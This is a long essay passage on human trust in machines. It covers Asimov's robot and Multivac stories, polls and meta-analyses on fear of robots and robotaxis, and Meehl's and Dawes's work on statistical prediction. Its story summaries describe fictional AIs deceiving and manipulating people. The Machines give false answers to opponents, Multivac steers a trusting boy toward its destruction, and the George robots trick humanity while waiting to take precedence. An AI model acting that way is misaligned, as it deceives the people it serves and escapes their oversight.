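Other readers have taken Calvin's view to be Asimov's own. Asimov Reviews finds in the story a "paternalistic attitude" to computers, which can be kinder about our futures than we are if people program them properly. Blaha (2019), in *The Robot Stories by Isaac Asimov*, likewise describes the late machines as benevolent managers of human affairs. This reading has a good deal of support in the story. The Machines have ended famine and war. Vrasayana loses his plant but gets a job in the one that replaced it, with lower pay and less responsibility. The human government would be much harsher, and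 punish more people, if it adopted Byerley's remedy. He would outlaw the Society, dismiss every member from any responsible post and make applicants for such posts swear that they do not belong, which would mean "a certain surrender of basic civil liberties".

Calvin adds that humanity never controlled its future anyway, because climate, economic forces and war always shaped it. This is her weakest argument. The climate does not ruin people for trying to control it, whereas the Machines punish people for their opinions by giving false answers to those who rely on them for true ones. The public agreed to follow good economic advice and has not been asked about anything else.

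The story also reads as a warning that the Machines could weaken their own safeguard. In "Little Lost Robot", the government had to order the manufacturer to weaken the First Law, which protected each person. Here, if Calvin is right, the Machines have reinterpreted the law themselves so that they can harm a few people for the sake of humanity. They also decide what humanity needs, and no one can check or repeal the new rule.

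Asimov probably leaned towards "wonderful" in 1950, since his character Calvin is usually right. But the reasons he gave her better support "horrible", because she would be just as confident if the Machines were mistaken.

### An election with one voter

In *Robot Dreams*, Asimov recalls that he used to call his giant thinking machines "brains" and began writing about computers only after the public had heard of real ones. He modelled the name of Multivac, his best-known fictional computer, on UNIVAC, an early commercial computer whose name he wrongly thought meant a machine with one vacuum tube.

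In "Franchise" (1955), the computer Multivac chooses the government of the United States. When Asimov wrote the story, computers had just begun to predict elections from a small number of votes. His fictional machines need fewer and fewer votes until, by 2008, they need only one voter. Multivac selects Norman Muller, a department-store clerk in Bloomington, Indiana, as the most representative American of the year. For nearly three hours, technicians read him questions, including one about the price of eggs, while instruments measure how strongly he feels. Multivac combines the results with data it already has to settle thousands of elections, from the presidency to local council seats.

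"Now we don't question Multivac, do we?" says the agent who brings Norman the news. When Norman asks whether it could make a mistake, the agent admits that it could, but the only errors he can think of concern the choice of voter, such as a man picked in 1993 who died of a stroke two hours before anyone could notify him. While everybody voted, people could compare a computer's forecast with the count. Now that the forecast has replaced the count, Americans would never find out if Multivac installed a president whom most of them would have rejected. People presumably came to trust the early machines because their forecasts matched real results, and they still trust Multivac although they can no longer check its forecasts.

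Attitudes change across the three generations of Norman's household. His father-in-law, Matthew, remembers casting a vote and resents a machine that tells him how he would have voted. "Maybe I want to vote cockeyed just for the pleasure of it," he says. Matthew's granddaughter, Linda, cannot picture the old system. When he tells her that everybody used to vote, she asks how they knew whom to vote for, and whether Multivac told them.

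Norman is frightened of the responsibility. His wife tells him he has none, because it is Multivac's responsibility and "everyone knows that". But Norman knows that the public, though it trusts the computer, blames the voter for a bad result. People still blame an unpopular administration on "the goddam MacComber vote", after the truck farmer whom Multivac questioned in 1988. By the end of his session Norman is proud to have exercised the nation's "free, untrammeled franchise", although when he asks who won, the technician is not allowed to tell him.

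### Arithmetic as a military secret

Three years later, in "The Feeling of Power", Asimov imagined a society that has trusted computers for so long that people have forgotten how to multiply. Computers have designed other computers for generations, as in "The Evitable Conflict", and no one knows how they work. Then Myron Aub, a low-grade technician who rebuilds ancient computers as a hobby, learns to do their calculations with pencil and paper. When his superior presents him to a general and a congressman, Aub says that nine times seven is sixty-three, and the congressman checks the answer on a pocket computer.

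Every check in the story tests a person against a machine. The general makes Aub multiply 5,738 by 7,239, accuses him of magic-making, and accepts his answer, 41,537,382, when the computer agrees. Aub knows that seven threes are twenty-one only because it has always been twenty-one on the computer. Loesser, a computer executive, worries that the human mind is capricious and asks what guarantee there is that it will give the same answer each time. No one thinks of using Aub's method to check the computers. People have treated the machines' answers as correct by definition for so long that they see agreement with a machine as a test of the person.

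The military takes an interest in Aub's skill because Earth is fighting a long war with Deneb, in which each side's computers cancel out the other's. The general sees that human calculators could replace expensive computers in missiles, since "a man is much more dispensable than a computer". Until then, dependence on computers had left people unable to do arithmetic but had also kept them out of the missiles. Aub kills himself. His superior stands at the grave, works out nine times seven in his head, and enjoys the feeling of power.

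Asimov later noted with some satisfaction that pocket computers arrived about a decade after the story, and that educators had begun to worry about arithmetic. Researchers have since measured how automation affects people's skills in several kinds of work.

In another story from 1958, "All the Troubles of the World", Multivac secretly wants to die. It holds facts about each of four billion people and uses them to predict crimes so that officials can prevent them. When the authorities detain a man because of such a prediction, his son asks Multivac how to help him. Multivac gives the boy directions that would lead to its own destruction, and officials stop him just in time. It reveals its wish when one of them asks what it wants. Multivac uses the boy's trust for an aim he could not work out from its advice, as the Machines of 1950 did with people's trust if Calvin is right, though their aim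 was to preserve themselves.

### The computer that nobody used

Multivac gets the credit for defeating Deneb in "The Machine That Won the War" (1961). While crowds celebrate, three of the men responsible confess to one another in its underground chambers. John Henderson, the chief programmer, says the data became worthless in the second half of the war because commanders and officials hid bad news to protect themselves. He altered the figures by intuition "till they looked right". Max Jablonsky, who interpreted the results, says this made no difference because he adjusted the output by intuition as well. He knew it was unreliable, since his best technicians had gone and he couldn't trust the replacement parts. Lamar Swift, who made the final decisions, had suspected as much and flipped a coin when he faced a hard choice.

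Swift gave Multivac's advice no weight on the hardest decisions, although Asimov's war leaders officially deferred to it completely. Calvin's method of correcting for disobedience fails when advice is given no weight. Henderson also fooled Multivac with invented data for years, although Mackenzie thought nobody could make false data consistent enough to fool a Machine. Multivac may, however, have been in no condition to detect it.

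None of the three men could tell the others what he had done. Henderson says that the whole war effort depended on Multivac and that belief in it kept up morale. If he had reported the truth, Swift would have had to replace him and refuse to believe him. So each man worked around the computer alone, thinking the others relied on it. People outside the chamber know only that Earth followed Multivac and won. They will trust it more in the next war, although the victory is not evidence of its reliability because Multivac did not produce it.

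Swift's coin could have won the war only if he was very lucky or if many of the choices were so evenly balanced that it hardly mattered which he took. With ten decisions, each with one right answer out of two, he would have had one chance in 1,024 of getting them all right. Interesting Literature's *Summary and Analysis of Isaac Asimov's 'The Machine That Won the War'* (2023) argues that trusting the coin and trusting Multivac are equivalent, because both let a person avoid responsibility. That fits what Swift says about the horror of deciding, but he adds that Multivac never relieved him of it, because he could not be certain that its answers meant what they seemed to mean. He had no such doubt about the coin, since a toss was not supposed to reflect any knowledge of the war.

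### The fear comes back

Among Asimov's stories, "Sally" (1953) comes closest to a history of people slowly getting over their fear of robots, though only for a while. Its narrator, a former chauffeur, remembers when his employer bought one of the first self-driving cars and made him sit at the wheel in case anything went wrong. When new laws banned human drivers from the highways, people called it everything from communism to fascism. Then the killing on the roads stopped, the objections faded, and owners grew fond of their cars, so their trust had good evidence behind it as well as familiarity. But at the end of the story the cars kill a man who tried to steal some of them, and the narrator starts to worry about the millions of others. Asimov conceded that there was "more than a hint of Robot-as-Menace" in it.

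*The Caves of Steel* (1954), a detective novel, takes place thousands of years after the invention of robots. The people of Earth live in huge enclosed cities and detest the robots that are taking their jobs. A crowd in a shoe shop nearly riots when robot clerks try to serve it. Elijah Baley, a policeman, has to investigate a murder with R. Daneel Olivaw, a robot who looks human. Baley wrongly accuses Daneel of being a man in disguise and later of being the murderer. An expert in robotics then examines Daneel and confirms that the First Law is working. After that test and several days of working together, Baley comes to trust Daneel, and he has better grounds for it than anyone has for trusting the Machines. His neighbours, who haven't seen the test or worked with Daneel, dislike robots as much as before.

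In "Feminine Intuition" (1969), a robot called Jane wins trust simply through her voice. When she steps out of her crate at an observatory, all the scientists back away. She greets them in a warm contralto, one man straightens his tie, and soon they will not let go of her, although they have learned nothing about whether she is safe.

In "That Thou Art Mindful of Him" (1974), the manufacturer has spent two centuries failing to persuade people to accept robots on Earth. The Machines are long gone. After solving the ecological problems that threatened society, they decided that people's dependence on them was harmful and that the First Law required them to shut down. If they judged correctly, Calvin was wrong to call them inevitable "for all time" and too hopeful about how their rule would affect people. Keith Harriman, the manufacturer's director of research, thinks they were mistaken and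 that their withdrawal only strengthened the Frankenstein complex.

Harriman blames superstition for most of the public's distrust, but admits the critics have a point. The Second Law requires a robot to obey human beings without specifying which ones. In space, robots took orders from experts, but on Earth they would encounter orders from children, criminals and well-meaning fools. The company therefore designs robots that can judge who deserves obedience. The critics then object that a robot has no right to rank people, and Harriman cannot answer that objection either.

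He gives the problem to one of the new robots, George Ten, and promises to hide the source of any solution, because people would reject an idea that came from a robot. George Ten and an earlier model, George Nine, recommend starting with artificial birds and insects that control pests. These would be too simple to need the Three Laws, and once people got used to them, more advanced robots could follow. The plan would work on anyone who trusts robots as a single category, but a mechanical bird that eats flies for twenty years without harming anyone is no evidence of how a robot that decides whose orders count would behave.

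Harriman has taught the two George robots to judge people by their minds and characters and to ignore superficial differences. Left together in storage, they apply the lesson and conclude that they are the human beings most worthy of obedience. That conclusion gives the public a reason to fear robots. But as Writing Atlas' *That Thou Art Mindful of Him* summarizes the ending, the Georges have tricked people into replacing parts of the natural world with robots and are waiting for human anxiety to fade.

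Asimov described this story and "The Bicentennial Man" (1976) as the two climaxes of his work on robots. He called the first a tale of menace and the second, his favourite, a tale of pathos. In the second, a household robot named Andrew Martin carves wood, earns money, buys his freedom and slowly replaces his metal body with an organic one. The family that owns him is fond of him almost from the beginning. Outside the house, two young men amuse themselves by ordering him to take himself apart, and the Second Law obliges him to obey until a family member arrives. The manufacturer is so uneasy about his independence that it stops making robots like him.

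Andrew, the robot in Asimov's "The Bicentennial Man", spends decades asking the law to recognize him as a man. He has harmed nobody, so a longer record of good behaviour would not help. People still object because his brain will last for ever, and mortals cannot bear to call an immortal being human. Andrew has a surgeon alter his brain so that it will fail within about a year, and the World President declares him a man on his two hundredth birthday.

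## Whether fear of robots has declined among the public

In Asimov's stories, robots win over individual people, but the public stays wary for centuries. The real evidence covers only a few decades and looks contradictory. Dislike of AI has almost disappeared in recent experiments, but polls that ask the public the same question each year show no steady improvement in attitudes.

### Weaker aversion in experiments

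*Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) pooled 440 results from two decades of experiments with 76,142 people. In a typical experiment, researchers tell some people that an AI provides a service and others that a person does, then compare their responses. On average, people responded less favourably to AI than to humans (Cohen's *d* = −0.21).

Cohen's *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual answers vary. If the answers in both groups follow a bell curve and we pick one person at random from each, a *d* of −0.21 means that the person who dealt with a human gives the higher rating 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no aversion. This is a mild preference for humans, much weaker than fear.

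Responses varied widely around this average. People responded worst to robots and other AI with a body, and better to AI assistants and plain algorithms. They were also more negative about AI in transport and public safety than in business. The aversion faded over time, especially in judgements of the AI's competence, and was close to zero in the most recent years. Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, pooled 287 results from more than 119,000 people and also found a small, decreasing reluctance to accept AI. The two analyses probably share many experiments, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

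Measured aversion could decline across studies without anybody changing their mind. Suppose that people's aversion is always −0.4 for robots and −0.1 for software. If half of the early experiments involve robots, the average is −0.25. If only a tenth of the later ones do, the average is −0.13, and aversion seems to have nearly halved. Zehnle and colleagues found smaller effects in more realistic experiments, so a move from imagined scenarios to real products would also make aversion appear to fall. Researchers can adjust for such differences only if they have recorded them.

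The machines have also improved, so higher ratings need not mean that people have lowered their standards. The pooled experiments are good evidence that people now rate AI about as highly as humans in many laboratory tasks, but weaker evidence that people who once feared robots are no longer afraid.

### Europeans and robots

A repeated survey avoids some of these problems by keeping the question fixed. Eurobarometer, the European Union's opinion survey, asked about robots in 2012, 2014 and 2017, and Gnambs and Appel, in *Are robots becoming unpopular?*, analysed the answers of 80,396 people in 27 countries. Interviewers first described a robot as a machine that can help with everyday tasks without constant guidance, such as a co-worker on a factory floor or a robot cleaner. They then asked whether people viewed robots positively or negatively, whether robots were good for society, and whether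 robots were necessary for jobs too hard or dangerous for people. Gnambs and Appel combined the three answers into a score from 0 to 9. Other questions asked how comfortable people would be with particular uses, also on a ten-point scale.

| | 2012 | 2014 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General view of robots | 6.20 | 6.01 | 5.79 |
| Having a robot's help at work | 5.09 | 5.00 | 4.17 |
| Robots caring for elderly or infirm people | Not asked | 3.44 | 3.34 |
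| Having an operation by a robot | 2.90 | 2.99 | 3.19 |
| Travelling in a driverless car | Not asked | 2.71 | 2.87 |

The public's general view of robots was still favourable in 2017, but it had fallen by 0.21 standard deviations in five years. Comfort with robots at work fell most, nearly all of it after 2014, and Gnambs and Appel suspect that news reports about robots taking jobs were responsible. But separate questions about other uses showed that people had become slightly more comfortable with robot surgeons and driverless cars, the two uses they had liked least.

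Public opinion of robots in the EU declined even as contact with them increased. According to Robohub's *Study shows public perception of robotics generally positive in EU, but declining* (2015), more people had personal experience of robots in 2014 than in 2012, and those with more experience thought better of them. On its own, the increase in experience should have raised average opinion. Average opinion fell instead, so it must have worsened among people with experience of robots, people without it, or both.

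Gnambs and Appel offer one explanation, drawn from an older psychological theory about things that both attract and repel us. In this theory, the attractions dominate while the thing is far away, and the drawbacks weigh more as it gets closer, so a robot that may arrive at work next year is more worrying than one in a film. Gnambs and Appel still expect people to think better of robots after using them. Both could be true, because people hear about robots long before they use them.

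### Americans and self-driving cars

The longest survey series on fear itself comes from AAA, the American motoring organisation, which hasLinked attitudes to self-driving cars annually since 2016. The figures up to 2019 are from the trade magazine Automotive Fleet, including its later article *Most Drivers Remain Fearful of Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), and from AAA (2019). Those for 2021 to 2024 are from Teslarati (2024), and the last figure is from F&I Magazine's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025).

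| Year | Drivers afraid to ride in a self-driving car |
|---|---|
| 2016 | About 75% |
| 2017 | 63% |
| 2019 | 71% |
| 2021 | 54% |
| 2022 | 55% |
| 2023 | 68% |
| 2024 | 66% |
| 2025 | 61% |

Fear was lower in 2025 than in 2016 but higher than in 2021, so the apparent trend depends on which years are compared. The comparison AAA published in 2024 goes back only to 2021, which makes the apparent improvement just before that less certain. The latest drop may be due to chance. Kelley Blue Book gives the 2025 survey a margin of error of 4.4 points, and the margin for a difference between two such surveys is about 6. The 13-point rise in 2023 is too large to dismiss as chance.

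AAA's Greg Brannon linked the distrust to well-publicised crashes in which people relied too heavily on the technology in today's cars. That technology steers and controls speed under the driver's supervision, so its crashes are poor evidence about driverless cars. Some people may not know the difference. Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars* reported that 22% of Americans expected systems with names like Autopilot to drive the car without supervision.

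Brannon's explanation fits badly with another survey. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) covers about 2,000 drivers a year, who first watched a video explaining the levels of automation. Their trust in driver assistance rose, while their trust in self-driving cars fell. If crashes with driver assistance had frightened people, trust in driver assistance should have fallen first. The foundation instead suggests that news coverage of robotaxis driving past stopped school buses and through police scenes reduced trust in self-driving cars.

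Most newer American cars have driver assistance, so growing familiarity may explain why people trust it more. Asimov's George robots hoped that simple mechanical birds would get people used to robots and lead them to accept more advanced ones. That did not happen with American drivers, who became more wary of advanced automation even as they got used to the simple form.

The foundation also surveyed some of the same people twice, which is rare. In 2019 or 2020, and again in 2024 or 2025, 316 drivers chose the level of automation they would be most comfortable owning if cost were no barrier. Nearly half of those who had first wanted none later wanted some, and more than half of those who had wanted a self-driving car later wanted less automation. Some of this movement would occur even if people answered at random, because people at either end of the scale can move in only one direction. The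 totals are more informative. The number who preferred a car that drives itself in at least some conditions fell from 107 to 80, as calculated from the foundation's percentages. These drivers are not a representative sample, but the decline cannot be the result of different people answering.

Better understanding of self-driving cars has not made Americans more confident in them. In surveys by the research company J.D. Power, the share of Americans who could correctly define full automation rose from 43% to 58% in two years, but the company's index of confidence in it did not change (Pavlov, 2026, *Self-driving cars are clearer than ever, but Americans still won't get in*).

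British opinion seems to have changed just as little. In late 2026, when robotaxis had started to appear in London, Auto Express' *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* (2026) reported on a YouGov survey of eight countries in which 73% of Britons said they would be uncomfortable riding in a self-driving car. An earlier YouGov poll, taken after reports of accidents involving Tesla's Autopilot, had found the same share. Singapore had the largest share of people who said they would be comfortable, at 43%, compared with 31% in the United States and 20% in Britain.

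The experimental and survey results can both be right. Cars belong to the domain in which Zehnle and colleagues found some of the strongest aversion, and the Eurobarometer questions were about robots, which people liked least in the experiments. The survey questions are also mostly about comfort and fear, while attitudes in the experiments improved most on judgements of competence, and a person can believe that a machine drives well but still not want to ride in it.

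### What people say they fear

The fears in these surveys are mostly about practical problems such as malfunctions and job losses, not the Frankenstein complex. In the AAA Foundation's 2025 survey, 81% of drivers were very or extremely concerned that a fully self-driving car would malfunction, 72% worried about the price and 68% about hacking. When YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026) asked Americans about the disadvantages of driverless taxis, 59% chose technical malfunctions and the same share chose job losses for human drivers. In Britain, more than 60% expected driverless vehicles to be bad for jobs, which was also the unions' objection to robots in Asimov's "Robbie".

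These are reasonable things to worry about, but we cannot tell from the surveys whether people worry about them too much. In the same YouGov survey, 65% of Americans thought it was currently safer to ride in a car driven by an average person, and 7% thought a driverless car was safer. The question did not specify which company ran the driverless car or where, and the correct answer may differ between companies' taxis.

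### Before and after the first ride

Driverless taxis now operate in more than a dozen American cities, so researchers can compare the few people who have used them with those who have not. Bishop (2026), in *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car*, describes a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults in February 2026, which found that 71% would be uncomfortable riding in one. YouGov found that 4% had taken a ride by May 2026, up from 2% in March 2025. Scripps News' *More Americans are open to robotaxis, but many still have concerns* reports a much higher figure of 18%, from a survey by the car-industry company Cox Automotive. That survey came out only a few months later, so its respondents were probably unlike the general public.

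In Pew's survey, 40% of riders said they would be extremely or very comfortable in a driverless car, compared with 5% of non-riders. People who were already comfortable are more likely to try one, which may explain part of the gap. Cox asked riders whether their opinion had changed. Marketplace's *Americans are warming up to the idea of autonomous vehicles, survey finds* (2026) reports that 83% said it had improved. This avoids comparing different people, but it relies on riders remembering their earlier opinion correctly. A ride probably does reassure most of those who choose to take one. It may do less for the rest, 61% of whom told Cox that they were uncomfortable riding without a human driver. Offering free rides to a random half of a group of nervous volunteers, and then questioning both halves, would give a much better answer.

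Even if rides are very persuasive, too few Americans have taken one to change national opinion much yet. If riding caused the whole gap in Pew's survey, the 5% of Americans who had ridden would have raised the national share of very comfortable people by 0.05 × (40 − 5), which is less than two percentage points. Most polls could not detect so small a change, so they could show no decline in public fear even if many riders had lost theirs.

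YouGov's American polls show some signs that the public is warming to driverless cars. Enthusiasm for them was 26% in March 2025 (*Driverless Cars*, 2025), 25% that September and 32% in May 2026. Support for allowing driverless taxis in one's own town rose from 25% in the first poll to 31% in the last. Both increases are close to the largest that chance alone could plausibly produce, and worry hardly changed, going from 70% to 69%.

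The robotaxis' public mistakes did not cause a jump in worry over that period, but none of these polls asked the same people just before and after an incident. A June 2026 comparison of Texan cities suggests that incidents may harm a company's reputation more than that of driverless cars in general. FOX 7 Austin's *Poll* reports dozens of complaints from people in Austin about driverless cars stalling, speeding and crashing, and other complaints about cars illegally passing school buses. Yet 36% of those polled in Austin considered driverless vehicles safe, compared with 25% in Dallas and 22% in Houston. Austin also had the highest share of people, 73%, who wanted Tesla to stop operating its robotaxis until it could show they were safe.

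This would be an example of the specific trust that Lee and See recommend, since people seem to judge the operator separately from the technology. But the poll came from SAVE-US, a group that campaigns on the safety of these vehicles, and the cities differ in other ways. SAVE-US says that Tesla's robotaxis had at least 14 crashes in 800,000 miles. Without a count of similar crashes by human drivers on the same streets, we can't know from this figure whether Austin's distrust of Tesla is deserved.

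### How use grows without trust

Use of driverless taxis could grow while trust in them falls, as with AI in the survey that KPMG took part in. Business Motoring's *Two-thirds have doubts about driverless taxis on roads* describes a British survey in June 2026 in which 65% had doubts about using driverless taxis and 55% were likely to try one at least once. At least 20% therefore had doubts but were still likely to try one.

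Convenience can be enough to attract people who distrust driverless taxis. Another YouGov survey found that 79% of Britons had little or no trust in them, and that 85% would choose a human driver if price and convenience were the same. A company could therefore attract customers by making its taxis cheaper or easier to get, without first persuading them that the taxis are safe. When YouGov asked Americans in 2026 about the advantages of driverless taxis, 45% chose not having to tip, 40% availability at all hours and 34% not having to talk to anybody, while only 17% chose fewer accidents.

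Some people cannot avoid automated systems they distrust. In the same survey, 62% of Americans said they would feel unsafe as pedestrians in a city with driverless cars. They can refuse to ride in the cars, but they still have to cross the road in front of them. Jobseekers in Poland who distrusted the profiling program could not avoid it either. The number of people an automated system affects is therefore a poor measure of how many accept it.

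People also use automated systems without noticing. Gnambs and Appel point out that anyone who orders goods online may be relying on warehouse robots. But people tend to picture robots as humanlike, so a survey about robots largely measures their opinion of machines they have never encountered. This may be one reason people can object to robots in general while depending on several of them.

Passengers in London have used automated trains for decades. The Victoria line has run automatically since the 1960s, with a member of staff in the cab, and the Docklands Light Railway has had driverless trains since the 1980s. Yet in a survey on autonomous transport by the law firm Kennedys, only 31% of people in the United Kingdom said they were comfortable with the idea of autonomous trains. Many respondents live far from London and may never have taken one. Others have probably travelled on the Victoria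 line, seen somebody in the cab and assumed that person was driving.

Trains nevertheless seem easier to accept than cars. In the AAA Foundation's surveys, they were the only form of fully automated transport that American drivers grew more comfortable with between 2019 and 2025. Comfort with automated buses, taxis and private cars declined. A train on rails has fewer ways to go wrong than a car in traffic, so the preference is sensible. A general fear of machines does not easily explain it, because someone with that fear should be no more comfortable with a self-driving train than with a self-driving car.

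## How statistical prediction earned its authority

If a machine has done a job more accurately than people, that is a better reason to follow it than feeling comfortable with it. Psychologists were collecting such evidence decades before driverless taxis, by comparing experts with formulas that anyone could work out on paper.

### Meehl's comparison

The American psychologist Paul Meehl's 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* made famous the question of whether experts or statistical rules make better predictions. Decisions such as whether to release a prisoner on parole, or admit a depressed patient to hospital to prevent a suicide, depend on predictions that can be made from the same file in two ways. In the clinical method, an expert reads the file and reaches a judgement. In the statistical method, a fixed rule based on the record of similar cases combines the facts in the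 file.

Many psychologists doubted that they could learn anything about an individual from a record of past cases. Gordon Allport argued in 1942 that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular delinquent from a broken home does not necessarily have an 80% chance of reoffending, because the causes in his own life will decide whether he does. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill made the opposite case for medicine, writing that if every patient is unique, a doctor's memory of earlier patients is as useless as the statistician's count. Allport would have been right if anyone knew all the causes. But a clinician with an incomplete file also has to judge from earlier cases, and we can test how well clinicians do this by counting how often they are right.

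*The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) describes the earliest such count that Meehl found. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess listed 21 facts about prisoners in Illinois, such as their age, offence and whether they had ever held a job. He gave each prisoner one point for every favourable fact. Of the 68 men with at least 16 points, one committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Burgess also compared his method with two prison psychiatrists, using the records of 1,000 men.

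| | Correct when predicting that a man would keep parole | Correct when predicting that he would violate it |
|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Burgess's points | 86% | 51% |

Burgess's points narrowly beat the better psychiatrist in the first column and tied in the second, but neither psychiatrist did well in both columns. The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", while Burgess made a prediction for everyone.

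Meehl reviewed about 20 comparisons and found none in which clinicians were clearly better. The largest later review, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), covered 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Mechanical prediction was about 10% more accurate on average. According to Recht's breakdown, it was substantially better in 46% of the comparisons and about as good in 48%, while clinicians were substantially better in fewer than 6%. A formula is therefore usually at least as accurate as an expert, but about half the time its main advantage is that it costs less.

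Meehl limited his claim to questions with a short list of possible answers, and to comparisons in which the expert and the formula have the same data. He thought clinicians were indispensable for open-ended problems.

### How crude a formula can be

Robyn Dawes, a psychologist at the University of Oregon, found that even a crude formula could predict better than an expert committee. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), he compared ways of predicting how faculty in his department would later rate admitted students. The admissions committee's ratings of applicants had a correlation of 0.19 with the later ratings, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. A formula using test scores, college grades and the selectivity of the college, with weights fitted to past students, reached 0.38. When Dawes put the three measures on a common scale and added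 them, the correlation was 0.48.

The committee's figure comes from only 23 students, so its true correlation could plausibly have been above 0.5. But the same pattern appeared elsewhere. At the University of Illinois, 80 students tried to predict the first-year grades of 90 others from ten facts about each. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the actual grades, while weighting the ten facts equally gave 0.60. Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan then tried 10,000 sets of random weights, requiring only that each fact count in the right direction, and got an average correlation of 0.51.

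Crude weights do well because changing the weights makes little difference to the scores. If two facts are unrelated, a formula that gives the first twice the weight of the second and a formula that does the reverse still produce scores that correlate at 0.80. Weights fitted to a small group also reflect chance patterns in that group, so equal weights can predict better for new people.

People still have to choose which facts a formula uses. In one study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded features of each and rated the overall severity of each case. The overall ratings did not predict how long patients survived, but a formula that combined the recorded features did. Dawes concluded that experts know what to look for but are bad at combining what they find. Machines have since become less dependent on people to select the facts. Recht points out that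 when Meehl was writing, machines could barely recognise printed characters, whereas language models can now process detailed health records.

### Why formulas win

A formula always gives the same output for the same inputs, and its weights do not drift over an afternoon or change because the previous applicant was brilliant. Dawes describes a demonstration in which researchers worked out which weights best imitated a particular expert's judgements, then used the resulting formula in place of the expert. For 26 of 29 clinical psychologists, the formula was better than the psychologist it imitated at telling psychosis from neurosis.

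Inconsistency makes an expert's ratings less accurate. If half the variation in the ratings is random, their correlation with the truth is about 0.71 times what it would otherwise be (one divided by the square root of two). The loss at Illinois was roughly this large, since the judges averaged 0.33 and the models imitating them averaged 0.50. However, models with random weights did as well as the imitations, so the judges' opinions about which facts mattered most added little.

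A second reason is how researchers score predictions. If 80 of 100 delinquents with identical files will reoffend, a rule that predicts reoffending for all of them is right 80 times. An expert who predicts that 80 will reoffend and 20 will not cannot use the files to tell them apart, and so will on average be right about 64 of the 80 and four of the 20, or 68 in total.

Recht proves a general version of this. Suppose that a share *q* of the people with a given file reoffend, and a forecaster gives each of them a probability *p*. If the penalty is the squared error, the average penalty is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. The best prediction may differ under other scoring methods, but it always depends only on *q*. If predictions are judged by their average score, then a statistical rule wins almost by definition. The proof shows that some rule is unbeatable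 on the available data, but the rule a hospital uses may not be that one. Dawes's results partly address this problem by showing that a rule can be well short of the best and still beat the experts.

### The experts object

Daniel Kahneman, quoted by Logg and colleagues, described experts' reaction to these findings as "hostility and disbelief". A university vice-president told Dawes that he had merely used poor judges. A hospital in Ann Arbor dropped a formula for diagnosing psychosis because it made obvious errors, although nobody had found a clinician who made fewer. The wine trade's reaction was reportedly "somewhere between violent and hysterical" when a formula predicted the auction prices of mature Bordeaux better than expert tasters did. The formula, described in Bishop and Trout's *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, accounted for 83% of the variance in prices.

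Some of experts' resistance to formulas is wounded pride, but experts also get misleading feedback. An admissions officer sees accepted students succeed, partly because of the teaching they receive, and never sees how the rejected ones would have done. Other critics complained that the formulas explained too little. One dean compared correlations of 0.4 and 0.2 and wrote that "twice nothing is nothing". A correlation of 0.4 does leave 84% of the variance unexplained but, as Dawes replied, it does not follow that a person could explain the rest.

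Dawes is less convincing when he responds to a young woman he overheard at a fair. She called it "horribly unfair" that a psychology department had rejected her on numbers alone, without an interview. Dawes replies that an interview would not have told the department what she was like either. This answers her complaint if she wanted a more accurate decision. But she may have wanted a chance to speak for herself, which she could reasonably value even if it made the decision no better.

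### A score of 73.4

The consistency that makes formulas accurate can also make them look more accurate than they are. An output is precise if it is fine-grained or repeatable, accurate if it is close to the truth, and valid if it measures the right thing.

Suppose a parole office uses a program to estimate a prisoner's chance of committing another crime within two years. It gives one man 73.4%, and gives the same result every time staff enter his file. The figure comes from an old table in which 80 of 109 similar prisoners reoffended. With so few cases, chance alone gives a margin of about eight points either way, so the decimal is meaningless. The prison has since introduced drug treatment, and only 40% of recent prisoners with this score reoffend, so the estimate is more than 33 points too high even though it is perfectly repeatable.

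Changing it to 40 might not be enough, because the records are of arrests, not crimes. If the police patrol this man's neighbourhood heavily, an accurate forecast of his arrest could be a poor measure of the danger he poses. The Oregon study has a milder version of this problem. Faculty ratings help determine which jobs students get, but they may not show who will make a good psychologist. Dawes concedes that the outcomes in such studies are "short-term and unprofound".

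If an expert rates the same file 60 one day and 80 the next, at least one rating is wrong. The program gives the same file the same score every time, so repeating the rating can't reveal an error.

### Numbers as a substitute for trust

Institutions have often adopted numerical rules without evidence that the rules were more accurate. The historian Theodore Porter argues in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials turn to numbers when outsiders do not trust their judgement, because a calculation makes a decision look less like their own choice. The US Army Corps of Engineers, one of his main examples, had to justify its dams and canals to Congress. Under attack from rival agencies and other opponents, it developed increasingly strict rules for calculating costs and benefits. French state engineers had a more secure position and could rely more on discretion.

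Lorraine Daston and Peter Galison's *Objectivity* (2007) traces a related ideal, mechanical objectivity, which is the effort to keep the observer's own wishes and interpretations out of the record. For years the physicist Arthur Worthington drew the splashes of falling drops as neat, symmetrical shapes. In 1894 he photographed them and saw how irregular they were. His photographs were more accurate than his drawings, but Daston and Galison show that scientists could value a photograph even when it was blurrier than a good drawing and less useful for teaching, because nobody had tidied it up.

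One of Dawes's stories fits Porter's account better than his own. In 1970 he suggested that his university use a points system to share out cuts in fellowships, and was told "you can't systemize human judgment". Six months later the committee adopted such a system because it had realised that it could not defend cuts made by intuition. It needed a decision that nobody could blame on favouritism, and Dawes mentions no new evidence that the points were accurate.

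An impersonal rule has some value apart from its accuracy. Burgess hoped his point system would make parole less political, and a rule that ignores a prisoner's connections does remove one kind of unfairness. But that value can keep a formula in use after it stops being accurate. According to Recht, medical risk assessments can stay unchanged for decades although they become ineffective within years. Inertia may explain much of this, but a hospital that used the assessments only for their accuracy would have reason to keep checking them.

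### The argument for deference

Meehl's evidence supports a simple argument for letting a system's judgement replace one's own:

1. The system is more accurate than I am on average.
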